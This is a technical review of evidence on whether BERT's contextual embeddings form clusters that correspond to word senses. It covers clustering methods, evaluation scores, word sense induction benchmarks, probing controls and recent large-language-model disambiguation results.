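Most of the evidence comes from BERT. Clusters of its embeddings often separate unrelated meanings, such as the vehicle and instructor senses of "coach", but they also follow tense, number and set phrases, and they divide many words that have only one sense. In a 2025 test built to reflect ordinary text, no method that worked without a dictionary did better overall than putting all the usages of each word in a single cluster.

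### The procedure

1. Collect a word's usages from a corpus, usually counting inflected forms such as "book" and "booked" as one word.
2. Run each usage through the model and keep the vector at the word.
3. Choose a layer, or combine several.
4. Choose a clustering algorithm.
5. Fix the number of clusters, or a rule for finding it.
6. Compare the clusters with senses, either by scoring them against sense labels or by reading examples.

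Choices made before clustering, such as how much surrounding text the model receives, affect the result. Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, used BERT to cluster the usages of 24 words in recorded British conversations. The clusters were least distinct when BERT received four tokens on either side of the word, about the length of one utterance, and most distinct with about forty.

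A method that is supposed to work without sense labels may still use them to choose the layer. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025, *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*) tried every layer and kept the one whose clusters best matched the labels in a development set. For the larger version of BERT with agglomerative clustering, this was layer 20 of 24.

Sense labels take a lot of work to produce, so some researchers use a substitute in the last step. The toolkit in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) uses the topic of the text in place of the word's sense. This makes large studies possible, but it cannot distinguish vectors that track sense from vectors that track topic.

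### Setting the number of clusters

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each usage to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its usages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It divides the usages into k groups even if there are fewer natural groups. If a word's vectors form a single round cloud, k-means with k = 2 cuts the cloud in half, because this lowers the total squared distance to the centres. For a bell-shaped cloud, the split removes 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the variance in the direction perpendicular to the cut, even though there is no gap between the halves. When the cloud is longer in one direction, k-means cuts across that direction, which in BERT may reflect tense or number.

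Researchers often run k-means with several values of k and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. For each usage the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If there is only one cluster, b does not exist and the score is undefined. If every usage has its own cluster, a does not exist. For a word with n usages, the rule can therefore choose only a number from 2 to n − 1, so every word appears to have at least two senses.

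Points spread evenly along a line have a silhouette score of about 0.63 when cut in half, so a high score does not prove that there is a gap, either. A word with separate senses can still score low, as the invented two-sense word in 768 dimensions did.

One could add a separate test for words with a single sense. Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández (2020), in *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations*, suggest keeping a word's occurrences in one cluster if the spread of its vectors is below some threshold. But Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, found that some words with only one WordNet sense have widely spread vectors, so this test would also give wrong results for some words.

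Other algorithms don't require the number of clusters in advance, but they have a setting that indirectly determines it. Affinity propagation picks some usages as exemplars and assigns every other usage to one of them. It chooses the exemplars to maximise the total similarity between usages and their exemplars, minus a fixed penalty for each exemplar. When a word is frequent, adding an exemplar can improve the similarity for more usages, while the penalty stays about the same. More usages therefore tend to produce more clusters, even if the word has no additional senses.

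Agglomerative clustering begins with each usage in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. The researcher then has to decide where to cut the resulting tree. Mosolova and colleagues chose the cut by silhouette score, with at most 15 clusters. They also tried X-means, which starts with one cluster and keeps splitting clusters as long as a statistical criterion favours the split. Unlike the silhouette rule, X-means can return a single cluster.

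Some systems set the number of clusters using information from outside the clustering algorithm. *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns* (2018) uses seven clusters for every word because this roughly matched the number of senses in the test corpus. *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization* (2022) uses a separate score that estimates how many meanings a word has.

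### What the clusters contain

Giulianelli and colleagues collected about 1.3 million usages of 99 words from American texts of 1910 to 2009. They summed the vectors from all of BERT's layers, standardised the results and clustered them with k-means, using the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from 2 to 10. They call the clusters usage types because they regard word meaning as continuous. They read the five usages closest to each cluster's centre to find out what its members had in common.

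Many of the groups matched senses. "Curious" divided into uses describing strange things and uses describing inquisitive people. "Curtain" had four groups, two for pieces of cloth and two for metaphorical barriers. Other divisions were grammatical, as when "refuse" followed by "to" formed its own group. Names and set phrases also formed groups, such as the "Bell" in "Alexander Graham Bell". "Doubt" divided into affirmative contexts ("there is still doubt") and negative ones ("beyond a reasonable doubt"), which no dictionary would treat as two senses.

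The clustering also produced outright errors. "Maybe" was split into two groups because the procedure did not allow a single group. Phrases like "tenure-track faculty position" appeared in two groups, and one group for "address" mixed a person's manner of address with network addresses. The usages closest to a centre are the most typical, so reading only five of them probably makes the groups look cleaner than they are.

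Giulianelli and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of 3,285 pairs of usages of 16 words. BERT's similarity scores correlated significantly with the ratings for ten of the words, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.45. Agreement among the raters was 0.59. This result supports the distances used for clustering, but it does not test where the cluster boundaries fall.

*Capturing Evolution in Word Usage* (Martinc, Montariol and colleagues, 2020) compared several clustering methods on just under 100 words in American texts from the 1960s to the 1990s. Affinity propagation produced an average of 160 clusters per word. "Woman", which occurred more than 20,000 times, had 972 clusters, while "negligence", which occurred 76 times, had 10. Across words, the number of clusters correlated with frequency at 0.875.

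These clusters are clearly not senses, but they were useful for measuring changes in meaning. Martinc and colleagues measured how differently each word's usages were distributed over its clusters in different decades, and compared this with human ratings of how much the word's meaning had changed. With a BERT model further trained on the same texts, clustering by affinity propagation gave a rank correlation of 0.510 with the ratings. K-means gave 0.508 with five clusters, 0.392 with three and 0.337 with a hundred. The silhouette score was almost the same for the best method, affinity propagation (0.043), and the worst, k-means with a hundred clusters (0.042), so it did not help in choosing between them.

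A clustering method can detect change without finding senses, because any cluster concentrated in one decade counts as evidence of change. Human raters considered the meaning of "neutron" stable, for example, but the best method ranked it ninth for change. One large cluster for the word contained only sentences from the 1990s about neutron stars. Another contained only sentences from the 1960s, many of which described the wonders of the subatomic world in an elevated style. Martinc and colleagues warn that a cluster represents a particular usage or context and need not correspond to a sense.

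Yenicelik and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with WordNet senses. They first reduced the vectors to their main principal components and trained a linear classifier to separate the two most common senses of each of the words "was", "one" and "is". The classifier was right 80 per cent of the time with 20 components and 89 per cent with 100. The senses of each word therefore occupy different regions of the vector space, at least to a fair extent.

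They then tested whether there were gaps between such regions. With default settings, none of their five algorithms found distinct clusters. The group next ran 300 trials to find the settings that best matched WordNet, and scored them with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This index counts the pairs of usages that two groupings treat alike, either by keeping both usages together or by separating them, and corrects for chance:

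ARI = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement).

The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. A modified version of Chinese Whispers, a graph-based algorithm, scored highest at 0.457. Affinity propagation reached 0.316, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, reached only 0.170. These are the highest scores from a search that used sense labels, so a researcher without labels should expect lower ones.

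Yenicelik and colleagues conclude that word senses in BERT form regions that blend seamlessly into each other, and that syntax and sentiment shape these regions along with meaning. For example, the best clustering algorithm divided occurrences of "arms" into four groups. One was about weapons, and they describe the other three as a person's arms in frightened, loving and confident contexts. But the sample sentence for the confident group is about the robotic arms of a space shuttle, so a different topic or a separate mechanical sense would explain that group at least as well as sentiment.

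Yavas (2024), in *Assessing the Significance of Encoded Information in Contextualized Representations*, tested more systematically what BERT's clusters have in common. Yavas gave k-means the true number of senses for each word, so k did not have to be estimated. The average ARI was 0.68 for homonymous senses and 0.36 for polysemous ones. The clusters therefore match senses better when a word's meanings are unrelated, as expected, since people also find such words easy to divide into senses.

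Yavas then described each sentence by simple features, including the words and punctuation in it, the target's tense or number, and its position. Classifiers using these features predicted a usage's cluster better than its sense, with F1 scores of 0.82 for clusters and 0.76 for senses (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Ten selected features were enough to predict the clusters with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.39 for ten random features. This part of the study covered only ten words, with two senses each.

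Results differed greatly between homonyms such as "foot" and "ask". "Foot" divided perfectly into the body part and the unit of length, and the selected features made sense. "Inch" and a preceding number marked the unit, while a preceding pronoun, as in "his feet", marked the body part. The clusters for "ask" matched its two senses, requesting something and asking a question, with an ARI of only 0.16. They depended on features such as the presence of "and" or whether the verb was the sixth token in the sentence. Yavas counts "ask" as a homonym because people had rated its senses as far apart, although many linguists would call them related. The average for homonyms might be higher under a stricter definition.

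Another way to judge clusters is to check whether they stay the same when the algorithm starts from different random positions. Haket and Daniels ran their algorithm 1,000 times for each word. The clusters for "family" and "system" were very stable, while those for "education" and "information" varied more. But stability is not evidence of senses, since the three grammatical groups of "phone" might be just as stable. Haket and Daniels interpret their clusters as contextual uses, which they consider finer-grained than word senses.

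### How scores reward or punish over-splitting

Suppose a word occurs ten times, eight with sense A and two with sense B. One system puts all ten occurrences in one cluster. Another divides them into five clusters of two, four for A and one for B. The second system never mixes the senses, but a reader of its output would think the word has five senses.

The B-cubed score computes precision and recall for each usage. A usage's precision is the share of usages in its cluster that have the same sense, and its recall is the share of usages with its sense that are in its cluster. Both shares include the usage itself. The score averages precision and recall over all usages to get P and R, then combines them as F = 2PR / (P + R).

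For the single cluster, precision is 0.8 for each A and 0.2 for each B, so P = (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68. Recall is 1, which gives F = 0.81. For the five pairs, precision is 1. Each A shares a cluster with only two of the eight A usages, counting itself, so its recall is 0.25, while each B has a recall of 1. The average is R = (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.4, which gives F = 0.57, much lower than the single cluster's score even though all five pairs are pure.

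Other scores rank the same groupings differently. Purity is the share of usages whose sense is the most common one in their cluster. V-measure combines homogeneity (each cluster contains only one sense) and completeness (each sense falls in only one cluster).

| Grouping of the ten usages | Purity | V-measure | ARI | B-cubed F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two senses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
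| A divided into six and two, B whole | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| One cluster | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Two clusters, each with four A and one B | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.58 |
| Five pure pairs | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Ten clusters of one usage | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Purity and B-cubed precision never fall when a cluster is split, and both reach 1 when every usage has its own cluster. V-measure falls as splitting continues, but it is 0 when all usages of a two-sense word are in one cluster, so putting ten usages in ten clusters still scores higher than putting them in one. Mosolova and colleagues criticise normalised mutual information (NMI), another common score, for rising when a system divides one sense into several pure clusters. On a 2010 test, giving every usage its own cluster scored 19.5 on NMI, while the actual systems scored between 4.6 and 8.1.

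B-cubed F has the opposite weakness, because it heavily penalises splitting a sense across clusters. It gives almost the same score to the five pairs, which separate the senses completely, as to the two mixed clusters, which contain no information about them. A system that isolates sense B but makes one unnecessary cut in sense A scores 0.82, barely more than a system that puts every occurrence in a single cluster. The vectors may therefore contain a good deal of sense information even when their clusters fail to beat a single cluster on this measure.

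### A test with ordinary word frequencies

Mosolova and colleagues argue that earlier tests favoured systems that split a word's occurrences into several clusters. A popular test from 2010 has 100 words with 3.79 senses on average, and one from 2013 has 50 words, most with 100 usages each. Most words in ordinary text have few senses and few occurrences, so a system that processes a whole corpus has to identify which words not to split.

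They therefore drew their evaluation data from SemCor. For nouns, verbs and adjectives separately, they randomly picked words that occur at least twice until they had about 10,000 usages. They then split the words into a development set, for choosing settings, and a test set. The development set has 15,308 usages of 1,271 words, averaging 1.94 senses each. Their main score is B-cubed F, multiplied by 100 and weighted so that frequent words count for more. The table gives results on the development set.

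| Method | All | Verbs | Nouns | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 73.6 | 65.7 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| PolyLM | 73.0 | 68.5 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| BERT-large, agglomerative | 71.1 | 65.8 | 72.3 | 75.7 |
| BERT-large, X-means | 70.2 | 63.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| BERT-large tuned on Wiktionary, agglomerative | 71.8 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o, by prompt | 66.9 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, by prompt | 64.2 | 68.7 | 65.5 | 58.0 |
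| One cluster per usage | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

PolyLM, a 2021 language model, learns a fixed number of sense vectors for each word during training. It came close to the single-cluster baseline but did not beat it. Clustering the embeddings of BERT and its variants gave scores of about 70 to 72.

Words with one sense explain much of the baseline's success. If a system splits ten usages of such a word into two equal clusters, its score for the word drops from 1 to 0.67. The silhouette rule splits every word with at least three usages. But X-means could return a single cluster and still scored below the baseline, so the rule cannot be the only reason systems lose to it. The single-cluster baseline also beat the best system on the 2010 test, where words have several senses, with a B-cubed F of 64.1 against 52.8. PolyLM beat the baseline on the 2013 test, by 66.7 to 61.2, on a version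 of the score that allows several senses per usage.

Verbs are the exception on the new data. They have 2.39 senses on average, so putting all of a verb's occurrences in one cluster lowers the score more. BERT-large beat this single-cluster baseline by only 0.1 points, PolyLM by 2.8 and Llama by 3.0. PolyLM and GPT-4o also beat the baseline on NMI, scoring 33.6 and 29.2 against 28.1.

GPT-4o and Llama were given all the sentences containing a word in one prompt and asked for a sense identifier for each. Their internal vectors were not clustered, so the scores don't show whether those vectors form clusters. The Llama models tended to lose track of the task after about 300 sentences. GPT-4o did not, but all the models sometimes added explanations or refused to answer. The models date from 2024 and were told not to explain their answers, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models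 could do with time to reason.

When Mosolova and colleagues added up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, BERT-large's score rose from 71.1 to 73.6, matching the baseline. Adding ten Wikibooks sentences per word helped about as much as adding three sentences written by GPT-4o for every usage, although the GPT-4o sentences were about four times as numerous in total.

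Clearly beating the baseline required Wiktionary, the free online dictionary. The best system tuned BERT to give similar vectors to Wiktionary's examples of the same sense, forced these examples into the same cluster, and set the number of clusters to the number of senses in Wiktionary. With 100 Wikibooks sentences per word, it scored 75.7. Using silhouette to choose the number of clusters instead gave 73.8, barely above the baseline. Wiktionary's number did better in 13 of 14 such comparisons, even though WordNet, which supplied the correct answers, divides words into senses differently. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in deciding how many clusters there should be.

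On the test set, the Wiktionary system scored 76.0, the single-cluster baseline 74.4, BERT-large with 150 extra sentences 74.0 and PolyLM 72.7. Mosolova and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the 0.4-point gap between the baseline and the best dictionary-free system is small enough that it might be.

These results depend on WordNet as the standard, so separating two uses that WordNet lists as one sense counts as an error, even if another dictionary lists them as two. The low average number of senses is realistic for processing a whole corpus but less relevant to someone studying a word they already know is ambiguous, such as "crane" or "paint". The test covers only English, and all the clustered embeddings came from BERT or models derived from it. The results are therefore strong evidence that BERT's raw clusters are a poor replacement for a sense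 inventory, but much weaker evidence about later models.

### Removing grammar before clustering

If grammatical differences separate usages of the same sense, removing those differences should improve the clusters. *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns* does this by clustering the substitutes a language model predicts for a word, instead of vectors. For "sound" in "This is a sound idea", the substitutes include "practical" and "comprehensive". The method reduces them to their dictionary forms, which largely removes the difference between "I booked a flight" and "I am booking a flight". There is no equally simple way to remove grammatical differences from raw vectors.

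Yavas, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Word Sense Induction through Adversarial Forgetting of Morphosyntactic Information*, trained a small network called a forget-gate to remove grammar from BERT's vectors. It turns each vector into a new one. A second network then tries to predict a grammatical label from the new vector, and a third tries to recover the original token. Training minimises

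L = −L(label) + L(token),

where each term on the right is the prediction error of one of these two networks. The forget-gate therefore improves when the label becomes harder to predict and the token easier. One forget-gate targeted morphology, such as tense and number, and another targeted syntactic role, such as subject or object. The erasure was only partial: a newly trained probe could still predict the morphological labels 76 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent before and 62 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

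Yavas and colleagues clustered SemCor nouns and verbs that had at least two senses with ten or more usages each. Removing morphology raised the average adjusted Rand index (ARI) from 0.210 to 0.232, and removing syntactic role raised it to 0.221. Verbs improved most with morphology removed (0.174 to 0.201). For nouns, the ARI rose from 0.251 to 0.267 but B-cubed F fell from 0.623 to 0.620, so whether nouns improved depends on the score used.

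The group also checked how often grammar misleads the clustering. For 80 of 540 words, BERT's clusters followed morphology although the senses did not. The senses differed in morphology for only 11 words. Syntactic role was useful for 59 words and misleading for 34, but removing it still helped slightly on average because the 34 words gained more than the 59 lost.

Removing grammatical information can improve or worsen the clusters. BERT's clusters for "area" mostly separated singular from plural, a distinction unrelated to the word's three senses, and removing morphology raised the ARI from 0.03 to 0.49. For "field", syntactic role helped identify the sense, because the sense in "field procedures" and "field techniques" almost always occurs before another noun. When the forget-gate removed syntactic information, the ARI fell from 0.62 to 0.26.

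A blunter method is to delete the direction with the most variance without checking what it encodes. Yavas, Bernard and colleagues tried this on BERT and RoBERTa in a later paper, *On the Relation Between Fine-Tuning, Topological Properties, and Task Performance*. BERT's vectors became almost isotropic, but accuracy on Word-in-Context, using only the similarity between the word's two vectors, rose only from 63.2 to 63.6 per cent. Training BERT to bring together words from the same broad WordNet category, such as animals or artefacts, raised it to 64.7 per cent. For RoBERTa, deleting the direction raised accuracy more, from 61.2 to 63.2 per cent, and accuracy with the category training was 64.8 per cent.

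## Tests against dictionary sense labels

Researchers can identify a word's sense from BERT vectors much more reliably with labelled examples than with a clustering algorithm, which has to find the senses without help. This success with labels is the strongest evidence that the vectors contain sense information. The usual test is word sense disambiguation, or picking the right sense from a list. The results support the readout claim well for broad senses and less well for WordNet's finer ones. They give little support to the clustering claim, because a classifier trained on labels can use a difference that accounts for very little of the variance in the vectors.

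### Choosing the nearest sense

The simplest method leaves the language model unchanged and represents each sense by the average vector of its labelled usages, as the first section described. For a sense s whose n labelled usages have the vectors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the average is

c(s) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

The system then computes the vector x of a new usage and picks the sense s with the highest cos(x, c(s)). If the training texts do not contain the word, the system chooses the word's most frequent sense. Always choosing the most frequent sense is also the standard baseline, which is hard to beat because most words have one dominant sense.

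In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues built such averages from SemCor with the 12-layer version of BERT. The method had an F1 score of 71.1 on a standard collection of English test sets, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for the baseline. (F1 here is the percentage correct when a system answers every item.) Accuracy rose steadily through the layers.

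*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues, 2019) compares each new usage with individual labelled usages rather than with averages. The system copies the label of the closest usage or takes a vote among several close ones. The table gives F1 scores for the single closest usage, using the larger BERT. For the two tests on running text, it shows the better result from two training sets, SemCor and a labelled collection of WordNet definitions.

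| Test | Most frequent sense | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2, selected words | 54.8 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| SensEval-3, selected words | 59.0 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval-2007, running text, coarse senses | 70.9 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| SemEval-2007, running text, fine senses | 48.4 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

The first two results were the best published at the time. On running text, the method scored far below the best systems, which reached 90.6 and 71.4. The two SensEval tests have their own training data, averaging 11 and 33 labelled usages per sense, while SemCor has about 7. Wiedemann and colleagues suspect that when examples are scarce, the closest example often resembles the new usage in some way other than sense.

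The invented vectors for "bank" in the first section show how this can happen. They lie near (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the first coordinate encodes grammar and the second encodes sense. If the labelled usages of each sense are half subjects and half objects, the grammatical differences cancel, and the averages are (0, 1) for the financial sense and (0, −1) for the river sense. Every new usage is then closer to the average for its own sense, although k-means divides the same vectors into subjects and objects. But if all the labelled financial usages are subjects and all the labelled river usages are objects, the averages are (10, 1) and (−10, −1). A financial usage in object position, at (−10, 1), is then much closer to the river average, so the system assigns it the river sense.

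### Broad senses and rare senses

In *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020) tested sense averages on 7,253 usages from the same collection. The larger BERT scored 73.5 with WordNet's senses, against a baseline of 64.8. When they merged senses that belong to the same subject area, BERT's score rose to 82.8 and the baseline's to 76.2. BERT removed about 25 per cent of the baseline's errors with WordNet's senses and 28 per cent with the merged ones, so most of its nine-point rise came from the task getting easier.

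Verbs scored lowest, at 63.2 compared with 75.1 for nouns. WordNet lists 41 senses for the verb "run", twelve of them for some kind of motion. Yet BERT improved on the baseline more for verbs (13.6 points) than for nouns (7.5), so the low verb score reflects how finely WordNet divides verbs at least as much as any weakness in the vectors.

Loureiro and colleagues built CoarseWSD-20 to see how well BERT can do under good conditions. The dataset covers twenty nouns, such as "crane" and "apple", each with two to five easily distinguished senses. The sentences come from Wikipedia, where the link on the word shows which sense the writer meant. The table averages the results over the twenty words. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each sense with equal weight, so a system cannot do well by ignoring the rare ones.

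| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 66.5 | 33.2 |
| Classifier on static embeddings | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT-large, nearest sense average | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| BERT-large, retrained for each word | 97.5 | 95.1 |

The classifier in the second row averages static embeddings of the text around the word. It uses no contextualised vectors, yet it comes within two points of BERT's sense averages. In an encyclopedia, the topic of a sentence usually determines which broad sense a word has, so a vector that encoded only the topic would do very well on this test. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a vector encodes more than the topic.

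BERT's advantage is clearer for rare senses. The training data for "pitcher" has 6,403 usages about baseball players and 18 about containers. Always answering "baseball player" gives 99.5 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of 49.9. The static classifier reached a macro-F1 of 69.2 and BERT's sense averages reached 100, though the test set has only 13 usages about containers.

Sense averages also need few examples. When the training data was cut to 1 per cent, their macro-F1 fell from 96.4 to 94.4, while the retrained BERT's fell from 95.1 to 74.2. Retraining teaches a model which senses are common, whereas an average has the same influence however many usages went into it. But each sense needs at least one labelled usage, because the method cannot choose a sense for which it has no vector. SemCor has no examples of many senses in the standard tests.

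The method did worst where the senses share a topic. For "bass" (the guitar, the singing voice or the double bass), sense averages identified the correct sense 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.2 per cent for the static classifier. The classifier can learn which words in the sentence matter, while cosine similarity uses every coordinate of the vector, including irrelevant ones.

Loureiro and colleagues also plotted the vectors for "spring". Those for the season, the water source and the coiled device occupied different areas, but uses that referred to the spring of a particular year, such as "spring 2005", formed a separate group within the season sense. A classifier with three labels does not distinguish that group, though a clustering algorithm might well count it as a fourth sense.

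### Comparing usages without a sense list

In the Word-in-Context task, a system decides whether a word means the same in two sentences, without choosing from a list of senses. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, who introduced the task in *WiC* (2018), paired example sentences for the same noun or verb from WordNet, VerbNet (a database of verbs) and Wiktionary. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) gives the example of "stream of consciousness" and "two streams of development run through American history", which the dataset labels as different. The labels still depend on dictionaries, although the dataset leaves out pairs of very similar WordNet senses. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs, so guessing is right half the time.

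One solution, used in *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), is to find the nearest sense vector for each of the two usages and check whether it is the same for both. Comparing the usages' own vectors is less reliable, partly because they are not averaged to cancel out variation from context. BERT's accuracy of about 63 per cent in the previous section came from this direct comparison.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, used sense labels only to choose sentences. They took 418 words with one WordNet sense and 418 with several, and drew ten SemCor sentences for each. For words with several senses, they made three sets: one balanced over the senses, one limited to a single sense and one random. The most frequent sense made up 71 per cent of the random sets on average and 47 per cent of the balanced ones. They computed self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors.

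In BERT, words with one sense had the highest self-similarity. Among words with several senses, self-similarity was highest in the single-sense sets, lower in the random sets and lowest in the balanced sets. This order is good evidence that vectors respond to sense, because the three sets contain the same words, so differences in word frequency or part of speech cannot explain it. Differences in topic and neighbouring words still could, because these change along with the sense.

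The gap between words with one sense and ambiguous words used in only one sense is harder to interpret. The vectors of an ambiguous word like "room" tend to vary more than those of a word like "hotel", even when all ten sentences use "room" to mean a chamber. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT learned during training which words are ambiguous, probably because such words appear in more varied contexts. But the contexts of these words may also vary more within a single sense, or WordNet may define their senses more broadly. In either case, the gap would be ordinary contextual variance.

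Ambiguous words are also used more often than unambiguous ones, and more of them are verbs. Garí Soler and Apidianaki therefore compared words with one sense, two or three, four to six, and more than six, balancing the groups first for frequency and then for part of speech. Self-similarity still fell as the number of senses rose, though the differences shrank. In English BERT, they remained statistically significant in most layers. In ELMo, only the difference between words with one sense and words with several remained significant.

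Word frequency is still a plausible alternative explanation. A classifier using the cosines between a word's usages correctly identified whether the word had one sense or several 79 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one using only the word's frequency. With 126 test words, this is a difference of two or three words. BERT had a larger advantage in predicting which of the four groups a word belonged to, with 49 per cent accuracy against 41 for frequency and 25 for guessing.

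Garí Soler and Apidianaki also clustered the usages of 56 words from the rating study by Erk and colleagues. In BERT's best layer, a word's silhouette score had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how well the human raters agreed about that word. BERT's clusters therefore tend to be cleaner for words whose usages people also find easy to divide.

### What a successful probe proves

A probe is trained on labelled usages, so a high score may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can divide almost any 769 vectors into any two groups. A perfect fit to the training data therefore does not show that the embeddings track senses, and the probe has to predict the senses of usages outside that data.

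Even this may not be enough if the test data share a shortcut with the training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To test a probe for parts of speech, one gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurs. This is the control task. One then trains the same kind of probe on the random tags and computes

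selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with low selectivity can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its score on real labels is weak evidence of what the vectors encode. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

The check assumes that only the probe, not the vectors, can account for success on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe scored 74 per cent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although another test had rated it the most selective. The assumption looks doubtful, since each random tag depends only on the identity of the word, and contextualised vectors retain much of that information.

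The standard control task also does not work for the senses of a single word, because every usage of "bank" would get the same random label. A better control would target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes of a model's reasoning, where the suspected shortcut is a step's position in the chain. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position, so the probe can use only position. For word senses, one could shuffle the labels among usages with the same topic. If a probe trained on the real labels did clearly better than one trained on the shuffled labels, the vectors would have to contain something about sense beyond the topic. The static classifier in the study by Loureiro and colleagues serves a similar purpose, and BERT improved on it only slightly for common senses.

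Coenen and colleagues showed that nearby text can cause a sense classifier to make errors. They took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". This didn't change the meaning of either "went", but in BERT's last layer the share of usages whose vectors were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.4 to 8.2 per cent. Adding a random sentence instead had no such effect on the vectors' similarities to the sense averages. BERT had evidently mixed some of the other sense into the word's vector.

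Coenen and colleagues also asked whether sense information lies in a small part of the embedding space. They trained a linear map to bring usages with the same sense together, then compared it with random maps of the same size. With 128 dimensions, the trained map scored 71.2 and the random one 69.6, both close to the 71.1 for the full vectors. A random map preserves most distances, so the trained map's good score is weak evidence for a special sense subspace. With 16 dimensions the gap was wider, 65.3 against 61.0, but the trained map was barely above the most-frequent-sense baseline.

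If a probe passes these checks, some combination of coordinates predicts the sense in texts like those tested, but the use claim remains untested. Other probes may read tense or topic from the same vectors equally well, so the readout claim can hold where the clustering claim fails, as happened with the invented "bank" and the words that Yenicelik and colleagues tested.

### Large language models

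Large language models now do very well at disambiguation when the prompt lists the senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage with one word marked and a numbered list of its WordNet senses, and asked for the number of the correct sense. On 4,861 usages of ambiguous words, GPT-5.5 was right 95.6 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9 per cent. Always choosing each word's most frequent sense would have been right 61.6 per cent of the time. With related senses merged, GPT-5.5 reached 98.7 per cent.

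A large part of the improvement comes from better labels. The same answers from GPT-5.5 scored 85.4 per cent against the original labels, 91.8 against a version corrected in 2022 and 95.6 against the newest version. The old label for "week" in "the past week" was the sense "a period of seven days starting on a Sunday", and three lexicographers all changed it to "any seven consecutive days". They reviewed 363 doubtful labels, and all three chose the same sense for only 124.

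The corrections carry some risk of circularity because variants of GPT-5.5 flagged labels as doubtful, so a correction could only move a label towards an answer that a model had already given. But the lexicographers did not know which answer that was, and Claude Fable 5, released after the labels were selected, gained almost as much from the corrections (3.3 points against 3.8).

Results from 2025 already look dated. According to Philippov and colleagues, Meconi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 83.2, matching the best specialised systems at 83.0, but was right on only 82.5 per cent of a 400-item sample, compared with about 91 per cent for a human expert. Against the same 2022 labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro now scores 92.1. A system with a high overall score can still make errors on rare senses, which *Inspicio* (2026) lists as a weakness of even the strongest systems in earlier studies.

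Models did better when they were given a list of a word's senses. GPT-4o did well with a list, but when Mosolova and colleagues asked it to find the senses itself, it scored below a baseline that puts all of a word's usages in one cluster. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of the list on six open models from the Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral families. On twenty nouns with broad senses, the models picked the right sense from a list 92.7 per cent of the time on average. They correctly judged whether two usages had the same sense 84.9 per cent of the time with the list and 78.5 per cent without it.

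Errors in choosing the sense of each usage explain most of the gap between 92.7 and 84.9, though Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign that comparing usages adds a difficulty of its own. If a word has two senses and a model picks the right one with probability 0.927, independently for each usage, its comparison is correct when both choices are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.927² + 0.073² ≈ 0.865. For five of the six models, accuracy on pairs was about the same as this formula predicts or higher. Only the smaller Mistral model did much worse, with 61.5 per cent against a prediction of about 81.

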